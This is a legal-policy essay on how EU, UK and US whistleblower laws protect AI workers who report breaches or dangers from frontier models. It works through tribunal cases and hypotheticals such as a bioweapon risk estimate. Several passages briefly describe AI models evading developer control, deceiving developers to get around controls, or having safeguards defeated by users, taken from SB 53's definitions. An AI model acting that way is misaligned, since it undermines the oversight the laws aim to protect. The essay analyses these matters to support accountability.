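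The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Signatories to the Code also commit to telling their workers each year about the company's whistleblower protection policy, and to promoting a healthy risk culture. METR's examples of such a culture include not retaliating against employees who take information about systemic risk to the authorities. This resembles a danger test, because information about a risk need not reveal a breach. But the Code is voluntary, and METR identifies the directive as the source of protection that workers can enforce.

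### How an open-ended duty reaches an unforeseen risk

In a hypothetical case, hundreds of hospitals use copies of one company's model to order medicines. Engineers at the company discover that all the copies react to rumours of a shortage in the same way and could exhaust Europe's supply of an antibiotic within a day. Managers decide not to investigate because it would delay the next release. This danger appears on no official list, and no statute specifically prohibits selling a model that behaves like this.

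Article 55 requires the company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources. This duty is open-ended because it states a goal and leaves the company to identify the risks. If the shortage is a systemic risk, the managers' refusal to assess it breaches Article 55. The directive counts omissions as breaches, and Article 87 applies the directive to breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who reports the refusal would therefore be reporting a breach of a listed law, although nobody who voted for that law had this danger in mind.

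The engineer's report has to describe a breach, not just a danger. If the company had studied the problem promptly and was working on an adequate fix, a report that the problem existed would not describe a breach. Under a danger test, the same report could qualify no matter how well the company had responded.

The same reasoning works for consumer products, because the directive also covers the EU's general product safety law, which requires products to be safe without listing every way they might be dangerous. In Korea or Japan, an open-ended duty would help workers only if breaking it could lead to one of the sanctions that the country's whistleblower law recognises.

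The Code is better understood as evidence of what Article 55 requires than as a complete list of the risks the article covers. According to METR, signatories to the Code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A company that had assessed all four could argue that it had done its duty and that Article 55 does not cover the hospital problem. But Article 55 only allows companies to use the Code to demonstrate compliance. It reserves a formal presumption of compliance for those that meet European harmonised standards, which are official technical standards. The Commission's own examples of risks, introduced with "such as", also include threats to fundamental rights, which are not among the four.

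The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Article 55 sets no acceptable level, so it is harder to say how much mitigation is enough. If an engineer thinks a safeguard is too weak, but the company has considered the evidence and reasonably decided that it is adequate, the engineer has a professional disagreement and may not have reasonable grounds to call it a breach. An engineer is in a much stronger position under this vague duty if they can show that managers plainly failed to follow a safety process, for example by ignoring failed tests or withholding them from the AI Office.

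### Where the duty stops

Most of the limits come from the AI Act itself. A provider whose model does not pose systemic risk has duties about documentation, copyright and training data, but no general duty to reduce danger. The computing threshold for systemic risk is low for frontier AI, at a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

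An employee who believes that a model below the threshold has high-impact capabilities could also report the provider's failure to notify the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact test. This would not work for a specialised model that designs proteins and does little else, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires it to perform a wide range of tasks.

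Purely internal use is a more serious gap. The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives a model only to its own researchers does not obviously do this, even if the model writes much of the company's code and can access its most sensitive systems. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive would protect reports about risks that arise solely from internal deployment. By contrast, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use.

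The worker has a reasonable argument if the company also sells the model in Europe, because Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The argument is much weaker if the company never intends to release the model. The uncertainty may protect some workers for now, since Article 6 of the directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a report is in scope. A court ruling that the Act does not cover internal use would make that belief harder to defend.

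The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and it excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The directive narrows this exclusion by protecting employees who report breaches that are very likely to occur. An employee could therefore report a company that plans to launch a model in Europe next week without having assessed its risks. An employee alarmed by a dangerous training experiment could not rely on this rule if no launch was in prospect, and would have to find a breach of some other law.

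National security limits protection under both laws. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still covers the civilian use. But the directive leaves the rules on classified information in place, so a worker could make a valid report about a breach and still be punished for including classified test results.

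A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice is still bound by Article 55. METR gives Meta as an example and notes that such companies must show compliance by other adequate means. Their employees can still report a breach, but they find it harder to prove what the company should have done. A worker at a company that signed can compare its conduct with the Code's detailed commitments, while a worker at Meta would have to rely on the general wording of Article 55 and whatever alternative measures Meta had adopted.

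Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. An employee who reports today that such a model has never had a proper risk assessment may be describing a danger that the Act does not yet require the company to address.

EU law may not protect the people most likely to report a breach of Article 55, even if their report clearly alleges one. AIWI points out that an employee based in California can use the AI Office's tool but will not receive EU protection against retaliation, which covers people whose contracts are under EU law. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California, and they must rely on American law for protection when they report a breach of EU law.

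## Danger without a breach: the UK test

An engineer in Britain who warns that an AI model is dangerous can be protected without identifying a law that the company has broken, whereas the EU engineer who reports the hospital model's flaw needs the managers' breach of Article 55. British law is less clear about how probable the harm must be, which matters for frontier AI because some of the worst outcomes that engineers worry about are improbable.

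### The seven headings

Section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* had six headings until April 2026, when sexual harassment became the seventh. The list is exhaustive (Lewis, Bowers and colleagues, *Whistleblowing Law and Practice*, 2020). A worker must reasonably believe that the information "tends to show" a matter under at least one heading, and that the disclosure is in the public interest. The examples below for the first six headings come from the government's guidance for regulators, *Whistleblowing*, and the last example is invented.

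| Heading | Must someone have broken a law? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal offence | Yes | An employer commits fraud |
| Failure to comply with a legal obligation | Yes | An employer lacks the right insurance |
| Miscarriage of justice | No | A court never saw evidence that would have changed the outcome |
| Danger to health or safety | No | Customers have eaten contaminated food |
| Damage to the environment | No | New business activities are likely to pollute local rivers |
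| Sexual harassment | No, but the conduct must meet a statutory definition | A worker sexually harasses colleagues |
| Deliberate concealment of any of these | Depends on what someone is concealing | A manager hides evidence of the contaminated food |

According to McGlone's *Whistleblowing protections for sexual harassment from 6 April 2026*, the definition of sexual harassment comes from section 26(2) of the Equality Act and covers unwanted sexual conduct that violates someone's dignity or creates an intimidating or degrading environment for them.

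The concealment heading could help AI testers. A tester whose manager deletes a dangerous result can report both the danger and the deletion.

Section 43B also applies wherever the problem occurs and whichever country's law governs it. An employee in London can therefore report that their company has broken California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, and British law will treat this as a report of a breach. But the section does not protect a worker who commits a crime by making the disclosure, or who passes on information they were given while someone was obtaining legal advice.

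### Breach of a legal obligation

Under the legal-obligation heading, a worker can be wrong about the law and still be protected. Babula, the lecturer who reported his predecessor to the CIA and the FBI, had the wrong offence in mind but still had a case. In a passage quoted in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes*, Lord Justice Wall thought it unrealistic to expect people in factories, shops and offices to know whether particular facts amount to a crime. According to Brightmine's *Whistleblowing*, protection also extends to workers who are honestly and reasonably mistaken about whether a legal obligation exists.

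However, a worker can believe that conduct is wrong without believing that it is unlawful. In 2014 Korshunova, a sales executive at a brokerage, found that her managing director was using her chat account to deal with traders who thought they were talking to her. She told him this was wrong and that her clients disliked it. The firm later moved three of her clients to junior colleagues and then dismissed her. The first tribunal decided that she had made a protected disclosure, because she believed there must be a legal duty to be open with clients.

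In the Employment Appeal Tribunal, Mrs Justice Slade set that decision aside and sent the case to a new tribunal (*Eiger Securities LLP v Korshunova*, 2016). The first tribunal had found that Korshunova reasonably believed her colleagues were breaking "some Industry Guidance or rules", but it had not identified any legal obligation she had in mind. The judge said that conduct can be "immoral, undesirable or in breach of guidance" without breaching a legal obligation.

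This ruling seems compatible with *Babula*, although the barrister Blake suggested in *Whistleblowing* that it might require *Babula* to be reassessed. Babula had a specific offence in mind but was mistaken about it, while Korshunova may not have been thinking of any particular legal duty. Tribunals also don't have to identify the source of the duty in obvious cases. *Eiger* gives the example of an employee who hacked into a school's computer system to show that it was insecure. Everyone could see that a leak of pupils' private information might make the school legally liable.

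The worker doesn't have to cite a law in the report either. In *Twist DX*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal treated a report's failure to mention illegality as evidence about what the worker believed, not as a bar to protection. But the worker must have held the required belief when making the report, so a lawyer cannot supply it later.

These rules affect reports about voluntary AI safety policies. Suppose a company promises to test every model for a month before release, then tests one for only a week. An employee who reports this only as a broken promise is in much the same position as Korshunova. They would have a stronger claim if they believed the promise was legally binding, for instance because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

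### Danger as a separate heading

A worker who relies on the danger heading does not have to identify a legal obligation. The heading covers past, present and likely future danger to the health or safety of "any individual", and it mentions no law, offence or duty. If it applied only when someone had broken a law, it would add almost nothing, because the legal-obligation heading already covers breaches of every law.

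A report can also be protected when nobody is at fault. The government's guidance could mislead workers on this point because it describes everything on the list as "wrongdoing". The Act defines its own term, "relevant failure", only as a matter that falls under one of the headings. A report about a model that becomes dangerous in a way its developers could not have foreseen can therefore be protected.

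"Any individual" includes people outside the workplace. Niall Armes, the claimant in *Twist DX*, warned the new owners of the business where he worked that a flu test could give false readings. He argued that a false positive could lead doctors to give vulnerable patients the wrong medicine and a false negative could delay treatment. One of his emails mentioned a "Black Swan event", which he said everyone concerned would have understood as a catastrophe such as a product recall.

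The employer objected that the emails never mentioned health and safety. The tribunal refused to dismiss the claims without a full hearing, and the appeal judge rejected the argument that a report must name the legal category it falls under or make it obvious. An AI tester who writes "we should not ship this" and attaches alarming test results could therefore have made a protected disclosure, although stating the danger plainly would make the case easier to prove.

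Danger to mental health counts too. *Twist DX* cites an earlier case, *Fincham v HM Prison Service*, in which the appeal tribunal thought an employee's statement that she was under pressure and stress was clearly a report of danger to health. A report that a chatbot is deepening users' delusions should therefore count in the same way as a report of physical danger.

### How likely is "likely"?

The word "likely" makes warnings about the future harder to protect. The leading case is *Kraus v Penna*, though the Court of Appeal in *Babula* rejected its separate ruling on mistakes of law. Kraus, a consultant advising on a company's redundancy programme, told one of its directors that the planned redundancies could breach employment law and lead to unfair dismissal claims, as Edwards recounts in *Public interest disclosures*. The company soon stopped using him. The appeal tribunal held that he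 had described only a possibility or risk of a breach, and that "likely" meant more probable than not.

*Kraus* interpreted "likely" under the legal-obligation heading, not the danger heading. An employer could argue that the word must mean the same under both because they belong to the same subsection. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Babula* quotes a passage that offers this argument some support. The passage rejects "may occur" as a paraphrase of the section and describes "likely" as a word "used throughout the subsection". But no reported appeal appears to have applied the *Kraus* meaning to the danger heading. Babula also argued that his predecessor's wish for a September 11 attack in London showed a likely danger to people's safety, but the first two rulings in his case dealt only with the alleged crime, legal duty and concealment.

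The employer could also cite *Bailey v Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited*, a 1984 safety case about a rule against making anyone lift a load "so heavy as to be likely to cause injury". The judges accepted that there was clearly a risk of injury, but held that injury had to be more probable than not.

Courts do not always give "likely" that meaning. In 2009 the House of Lords decided in *SCA Packaging v Boyle* that it meant "could well happen" in disability discrimination law. It has a stricter meaning in the rules on interim relief, which can protect a dismissed whistleblower until the full hearing. The worker must show that the claim is likely to succeed, and in *Ministry of Justice v Sarfraz* the Employment Appeal Tribunal took this to mean something nearer to certainty than mere probability. A tribunal therefore has some freedom to decide what "likely" means in the danger test.

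It may not need to use that freedom, because the phrase in section 43B is "likely to be endangered", not "likely to be harmed". A person can be in danger even if they will probably not be harmed. Someone who crosses a motorway blindfolded at a quiet hour will probably survive, but few people would deny that they were in danger.

### A 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths

Suppose a tester at a London AI company spends a month checking whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The tester concludes that releasing the model carries a 2 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, and tells the head of research. The company plans to release the model on Monday, and the tester knows of no law against doing so. The company dismisses the tester for making the report.

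If the deaths themselves must be probable, the tester loses, because the catastrophe has only a 2 per cent chance of happening and *Kraus* and *Bailey* both distinguish a risk from a likelihood. On this reading, the law protects a worker who reports that a loose stair carpet will probably cause someone to fall, but not one who reports a release with an expected toll of 200 deaths.

The tester may win if being exposed to a serious chance of harm counts as being "endangered". The release is almost certain to happen on Monday, so people are likely to be exposed to that chance, even if "likely" means more probable than not. The tester can therefore accept *Kraus* in full and argue only about what "endangered" means.

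The wording of the list best supports this reading. The environment heading requires that the environment is likely to be "damaged", while the heading about people uses "endangered". Parliament presumably chose different words for a reason, most naturally so that workers could speak up before anyone gets hurt. In *ALM Medical Services v Bladon*, which *Twist DX* quotes, Lord Justice Mummery said the legislation's purpose included the exposure of "potential dangers by those likely to have early knowledge of them".

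A case about winter driving also helps a little. In *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw*, an employee of a pharmaceuticals distributor sent three emails about dangerous driving conditions. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that together they could amount to a qualifying disclosure, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Cumulative effect of emails about dangerous driving conditions amounted to qualifying disclosure*. Most drives on a snowy road end safely, so the emails would have struggled to meet a strict requirement of probable injury. But the dispute was about whether to read the emails together, and nobody decided how probable a crash had to be. The judgment is also weak authority on the wording of the danger heading, because it misquotes the Act's "endangered" as "damaged".

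The employer can point out that Parliament used broader language elsewhere in the same Act than in section 43B. Sections 44 and 100 protect certain employees who tell their employer about circumstances at work that they reasonably believe are "harmful or potentially harmful" to health or safety. Parliament did not include "potentially harmful" in section 43B. In *Darrell Miles v Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency*, an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, the first tribunal accepted that an employee had reasonable grounds for believing circumstances were harmful or potentially harmful, but not for believing in serious and imminent danger. However, the judge in *Twist DX* thought that sections 100 and 43B were unlikely to produce different results on what the worker believed and whether the belief was reasonable. This comment carries limited weight because neither side had argued otherwise.

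The exposure reading seems better because it gives "endangered" its ordinary meaning and is consistent with *Kraus*. No appeal court appears to have adopted or rejected it, and it leaves several questions open.

A tribunal that accepts a 2 per cent chance might not accept one in a million. The heading's reference to "any individual" could also be an obstacle when the danger is spread across a whole population. If all the expected deaths were in the UK, the average risk per resident would be only about three in a million, and an employer could say that no individual is in danger. The tester could reply that the heading does not require anyone to identify the victims in advance, and that a bomb hidden in a large city endangers people even though each resident will probably not be near it.

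The answer also depends on whether the model has been released. If the company has not decided whether to release it, and the tester thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it will, *Kraus* could defeat the claim because exposure is not more probable than not. After the release, the tester can argue that people's safety "is being" endangered. That part of the test does not include the word "likely", so *Kraus* would no longer matter.

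The tester must also have reasonable grounds for the estimate, but the tribunal does not have to agree with it. In *Korashi*, an earlier case discussed in *Twist DX*, the appeal tribunal said that insiders' knowledge entitles their views to respect but also raises the standard they must meet. A surgeon who alleges that a patient died through negligence should have looked at the records first. Similarly, an AI tester would need to consider the safeguards and any contrary test results. The 2 per cent figure will be easier to defend if it comes from documented experiments than if it is a guess.

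No tribunal appears to have published a decision on a warning about frontier AI safety. *Twist DX* is a closer comparison than most because it concerned an insider's technical warning about a product, but a faulty flu test harms patients directly. The tester's model would do harm only if someone chose to misuse it, and no court seems to have decided whether the company would still be "endangering" people by releasing it.

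### When the danger is also a breach

The tester might have a second route through the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 3 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, people they don't employ are not "exposed to risks to their health or safety". This duty covers members of the public whom the business may affect, and breaking it is a crime.

The leading case on "risk" involved the Science Museum in London. Inspectors found that the museum had not properly maintained its cooling towers, which could have released the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease into the street. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove the bacteria had reached the air that passers-by might breathe. In 1993 the Court of Appeal's criminal division disagreed, holding that "risk" meant the possibility of danger. Later decisions exclude trivial or fanciful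 risks, but not improbable ones.

Under this interpretation, a breach could be likely even when the disaster is unlikely. The chance of 10,000 deaths is only 2 per cent, but if the company could reasonably reduce that risk and plans to release the model on Monday without doing so, it is very likely to expose the public to the risk. Reporting this could satisfy *Kraus* under the legal-obligation heading, and probably under the crime heading too.

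The Science Museum case shows that exposing people to risk can be unlawful before anyone is harmed, but it is less helpful on the danger heading. If "risk" means the possibility of danger, an employer could argue that "endangered" must mean more than being at risk.

Like the EU's Article 55, Section 3 states a goal and leaves the company to work out how to meet it. It has no computing threshold and does not require a model to be placed on the market, so its wording could cover a model that a British company uses only internally, if that use puts outsiders at risk. Protection under EU law is unclear in situations like this.

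Some dangers would still involve no breach of section 3. A company that has taken every reasonably practicable precaution complies with the duty, even if a serious risk remains, though if prosecuted it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The 1974 Act also applies mainly within Great Britain, so it would be difficult to use against a release that a parent company in California decides on and carries out. No court appears to have applied section 3 to the release of an AI model that a stranger might misuse.

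Under *Babula*, the tester doesn't have to win all of these arguments. A reasonable belief that the release would break the law is enough, even if a court later decides that section 3 does not cover it. But the tester in the example knows of no law against the release. If that means the tester believed it was lawful, they can't rely on this route under *Eiger*, and only the danger heading is left. A colleague with the same evidence who wrote that exposing the public to this risk "must be illegal" would have a stronger case, particularly if they could say what kind of duty they had in mind.

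### Harms other than injury and illness

The danger heading covers only health and safety, so only some of the risks in the *Right to Warn* letter fall under it. Its subject matter clearly includes loss of control over AI that could kill people, but it doesn't include entrenched inequality. Misinformation qualifies if it endangers someone, for example by persuading patients to stop taking their insulin.

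Loss of privacy usually has to come under the legal-obligation heading, as with the hacked school. This works for many reports because data protection law is broad. But if a model can lawfully work out people's political views from their shopping, an employee who finds this disturbing has no heading to use. The same employee could use the danger heading if the model was revealing the addresses of people hiding from violent former partners.

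Economic damage fits even less well. Suppose thousands of investors use the same AI agent, and an engineer finds that all the copies would sell at once in a crisis and could wipe out people's pensions. Unless this would breach financial regulation or another law, the engineer would have to argue that the resulting poverty would endanger people's health. Before 2026, workers had to use a similar workaround for sexual harassment, but harassment harms the victim's health much more directly.

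A recent case shows that an indirect link to danger may not be enough. In *Mrs L Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, the claimant had said that her employer lacked written contracts with some of the contractors that dispensed its medical appliances, and that this put users' health and safety at risk. She appealed after the first tribunal decided that this disclosure did not qualify for protection. An argument that a market crash would lead to job losses and then to illness would be even more speculative.

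Concentration of power is probably the largest gap. An employee might learn that their company plans to make government departments so dependent on its models that ministers could not refuse its demands. If the plan breaches competition law, procurement rules or some other obligation, the employee can report that breach. But none of the seven headings covers a lawful plan of this kind, even if the public would want to know about it.

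Ireland's 2014 whistleblower law, which Lewis and colleagues compare with the British one, has an additional heading for oppressive, grossly negligent or seriously mismanaged conduct by public bodies. It might cover a department that recklessly handed its decisions to an AI system, but not the company that supplied the system. In 2019 a group of British parliamentarians proposed protecting reports of "any harmful violation of integrity and ethics, even when not criminal or illegal". That wording could cover the company's plan. Parliament has not adopted the proposal, and the only heading it has added since is sexual harassment.

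## How grave and specific a danger must be: US tests

The London tester who foresees a 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths can argue that the UK's danger heading covers the warning. A tester doing the same job in San Francisco starts with section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which has no danger heading. Its broad any-breach test protects employees in every industry who report to a manager or the government what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. The section does not cover a warning of danger alone, however many lives are at risk.

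An AI company can do something alarming without clearly breaking any law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose new model can, once someone gets past its safeguards, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits after a disaster, but an employee who wants to warn the government beforehand has to guess whether such a statute exists.

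Other American legislatures have closed this gap by protecting reports of danger. They differ on how grave the danger must be, and California's SB 53 also requires it to arise in particular ways.

### "Substantial and specific"

The usual American formula comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects government employees who reasonably believe that the information they disclose shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". American courts still consider how probable the harm is, even though the formula omits the word "likely", which causes much trouble in the UK.

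The leading case is *Chambers v Department of the Interior*, which the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided in 2010. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told the Washington Post that she had too few officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway they patrolled. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify, and harm that could happen soon is more "specific" than harm in the distant future. Road accidents could be serious enough, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe.

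If the same formula applied to the tester's warning, two of the three factors would favour the tester, because the release is due on Monday and the harm would be mass death. Likelihood would be harder to establish, because the tester's estimate is 2 per cent. The employer could argue that the danger is too speculative, since a stranger would have to get past the safeguards, build the weapon and use it. The tester could reply that the estimate comes from experiments on a finished model. *Chambers* sets no minimum probability and no rule for how far the gravity of a harm can make up for its improbability. Bullock and Arnold expect the formula to exclude fears of "highly speculative future harms". That would probably rule out a general warning that AI may one day escape human control.

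The Act would protect a federal employee who tested the model for the Commerce Department, but not the company's own tester. Federal law protects some private-sector workers who report dangers, but it has no equivalent protection for AI workers. Railroad workers, for example, are protected when they report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, and that wording does not require the hazard to be substantial or specific.

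### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law applies the federal formula to private employers. Until 2022 most workers had to report both a breach of law and a resulting danger, but now either is enough. The worker must reasonably believe that the danger exists.

Illinois protects an employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as LawAI quotes the statute. Because the statute names employees, a danger confined to the workplace can count. Good faith normally means honesty, so a sincere but poorly founded fear might qualify in Illinois and fail in New York. Sayidali and colleagues say that states protect only reports of illegality, with New York the only exception, but the Illinois wording makes it another.

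Neither statute sets a minimum number of victims. The employee with the cyberattack results would have a good claim in either state without having to decide whether the release was legal.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted frontier AI frameworks inspired by SB 53. These frameworks affect the scope of protection less than SB 53 does in California, because workers in both states could already report dangers. But any new duty on AI developers still gives workers another kind of breach to report.

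### SB 53's danger test

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers who report a danger even if no law has been broken. Under section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The first requirement uses the federal wording with the adjectives reversed, but the second makes the test much narrower than the federal one.

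Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

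- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The San Francisco tester can probably meet this definition. Biological weapons are on the list, 10,000 deaths is far above the threshold, and releasing one pathogen would presumably count as a single incident. The definition requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", and a 2 per cent chance of that many deaths could well be material. The company might still argue that the danger is not "specific and substantial". It could also rely on an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

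Many other serious warnings would fail the test. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that a risk of 49 deaths is not enough, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. The single-incident rule may exclude more warnings. If an employee reported that a chatbot's medical advice could kill hundreds of patients, but one at a time and in different places, the deaths would not be counted together. Bad advice is also not one of the listed causes.

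The billion-dollar threshold may also help whistleblowers less than it appears to. Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, could destroy $2 billion of property in a cyberattack without hurting anyone. That meets the definition of a catastrophic risk, but section 1107.1 also requires a danger to public health or safety. A court might read that phrase broadly to give the property threshold more effect, but the plain wording favours the employer.

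SB 53's whistleblower test covers more models than the act's main duties, which concern frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 operations). The test refers to any "foundation model", a class with no computing threshold. An employee can therefore report a danger from a smaller model, as long as the company has also trained a frontier model or started to.

### Who may report a danger

Only a "covered employee", one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", can use the danger test. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could cover most staff whose work relates to safety, or only a small team that deals with catastrophic risks. The text gives some support to the wider reading, because critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in loss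 of property. Staff who guard against theft therefore arguably have the necessary responsibility.

On either reading, an engineer in another department who happens to see an alarming result may have no protection for reporting the danger. Contractors have none, because legislators removed them from the bill in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) acknowledged that this excluded external auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave.

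Even covered employees could misjudge their position because SB 53 uses two standards of belief. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must let covered employees report a danger anonymously within the company if they believe in good faith that it exists. Protection from retaliation also requires reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who had a good-faith belief but lacked reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and dismissed them.

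### Conventional explosives under the final text

LawAI used an example to criticise an early draft of SB 53. In the example, a company's tests show that its model, with a little prompting to get past its safeguards, gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The company keeps the results secret and makes false public statements about them. The draft required a risk to more than 100 people from one of four listed causes, and LawAI concluded that an employee who reported the company would probably have no protection.

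The final act halved the number of victims required, but this doesn't help the employee. One large bomb can kill more than 50 people, so the example might have met even the old threshold. It fails because the law generally treats a chemical weapon as one that harms people through toxicity, and a conventional bomb kills by blast. The model is also not acting without human oversight, because a terrorist is directing the attack.

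The act requires the model itself to evade its developer's control. The employee could argue that a model without working safeguards has done so, but here the user defeats the safeguards and the model does what the user asks. The answer would change if the model were an AI agent that might plan and carry out a bombing by itself, since a human who did that would be committing murder.

The cyberattack example fails for the same reason if a human directs the attack. Its estimated damage, in the tens of millions of dollars, is also far below the property threshold.

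The company's false statements give the employee another possible claim. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A lie about bomb-making tests may not break this rule, because the risk from conventional bombs falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The act also bars large developers from lying about whether they comply with their published safety frameworks. The employee would have a stronger case if the company's framework promised to test whether its models help people make explosives, and the company falsely said it had kept that promise. The company might reply that the promise was not legally part of the framework, because the act defines a framework by reference to catastrophic risk.

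Otherwise, the employee could look for a breach of consumer protection or securities law and rely on section 1102.5. LawAI's conclusion therefore still holds for a report about the danger alone, but a report about the lie is more likely to be protected.

### Breaches of the act and of company policy

More employees are protected when they report a breach of SB 53 than when they report a danger. Covered employees have express protection under section 1107.1. Other employees can rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports of legal violations in general.

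Employees can cite several duties in the act. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has already been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed to report such an episode can tell the government, but one who only expects an episode has no breach to report.

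Large developers must also comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so some breaches of company policy become breaches of law. This is related to an earlier, more controversial idea about what whistleblower protection should cover.

After vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a working group on frontier AI. Its draft report pointed out that a company might take a clear risk and violate its own policies without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider wider protection. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, worried that this suggestion would limit protection to cases where the company had broken its own policy. They argued that such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because each promise would give staff something to report if the company broke it, and a company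 could avoid such reports by promising nothing.

The group's final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), kept the reference to company policies. The passage, which the Assembly committee quotes, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. Nothing in it makes protection conditional on such a violation, so Bullock and Arnold were responding more to a possible reading of the proposal than to a firm recommendation.

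Their objection still partly applies if a policy violation is only one of several grounds for protection, because each new promise gives staff another possible violation to report. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring every large developer to have a framework. But it does not set specific safety standards, so a cautious company can still make its commitments vague.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, expected the act to have the opposite effect. In a letter the committee reproduces, the company argued that without common rules, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The act does make such cutbacks visible, since a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

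A vague framework would matter most to employees outside the covered group, who can report only breaches and so have less to report if the company has promised less. For covered employees, the danger test applies whatever the framework says. This is close to what Bullock and Arnold wanted, although they recommended the broader federal formula.

### Three proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" where AI may create a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. The bill sets no minimum number of victims and does not list causes,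 so it could cover both the explosives and the cyberattack.

The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. A worker who reported that former staff could still download a model would not need to show that anyone was in danger.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" are the bill's main weakness. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, argue that this wording requires the worker to show both a danger and an inadequate response. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and an employer could use even a cosmetic one as a defence. Gitau and colleagues say no comparable federal statute has this requirement, and they want Congress to remove it.

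The burden is lighter than this suggests because, under the bill's reasonable-belief standard, a worker who reasonably but wrongly thought the response was inadequate could still be protected. The standard does less for a worker who tells a manager about a danger an hour after finding it, since it is hard to say that the company has failed to respond before it has had a chance to. Read literally, the bill could leave the first warning unprotected and cover only the complaint that follows when nobody acts. The EU's Article 55 creates a similar problem.

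S.1792 also leaves out breaches of state law. If a contractor in California reported that a company had broken SB 53, section 1102.5 would not protect them, because it covers only employees. S.1792 would protect them only if the report also involved a federal violation, a security lapse or a neglected danger.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

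That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office describes the whistleblower section as protecting employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law". On that description, the section has no danger test and would not cover reports of breaches of other federal laws. However, the draft would create new federal duties that workers could cite, including one requiring large developers to comply with published safety frameworks.

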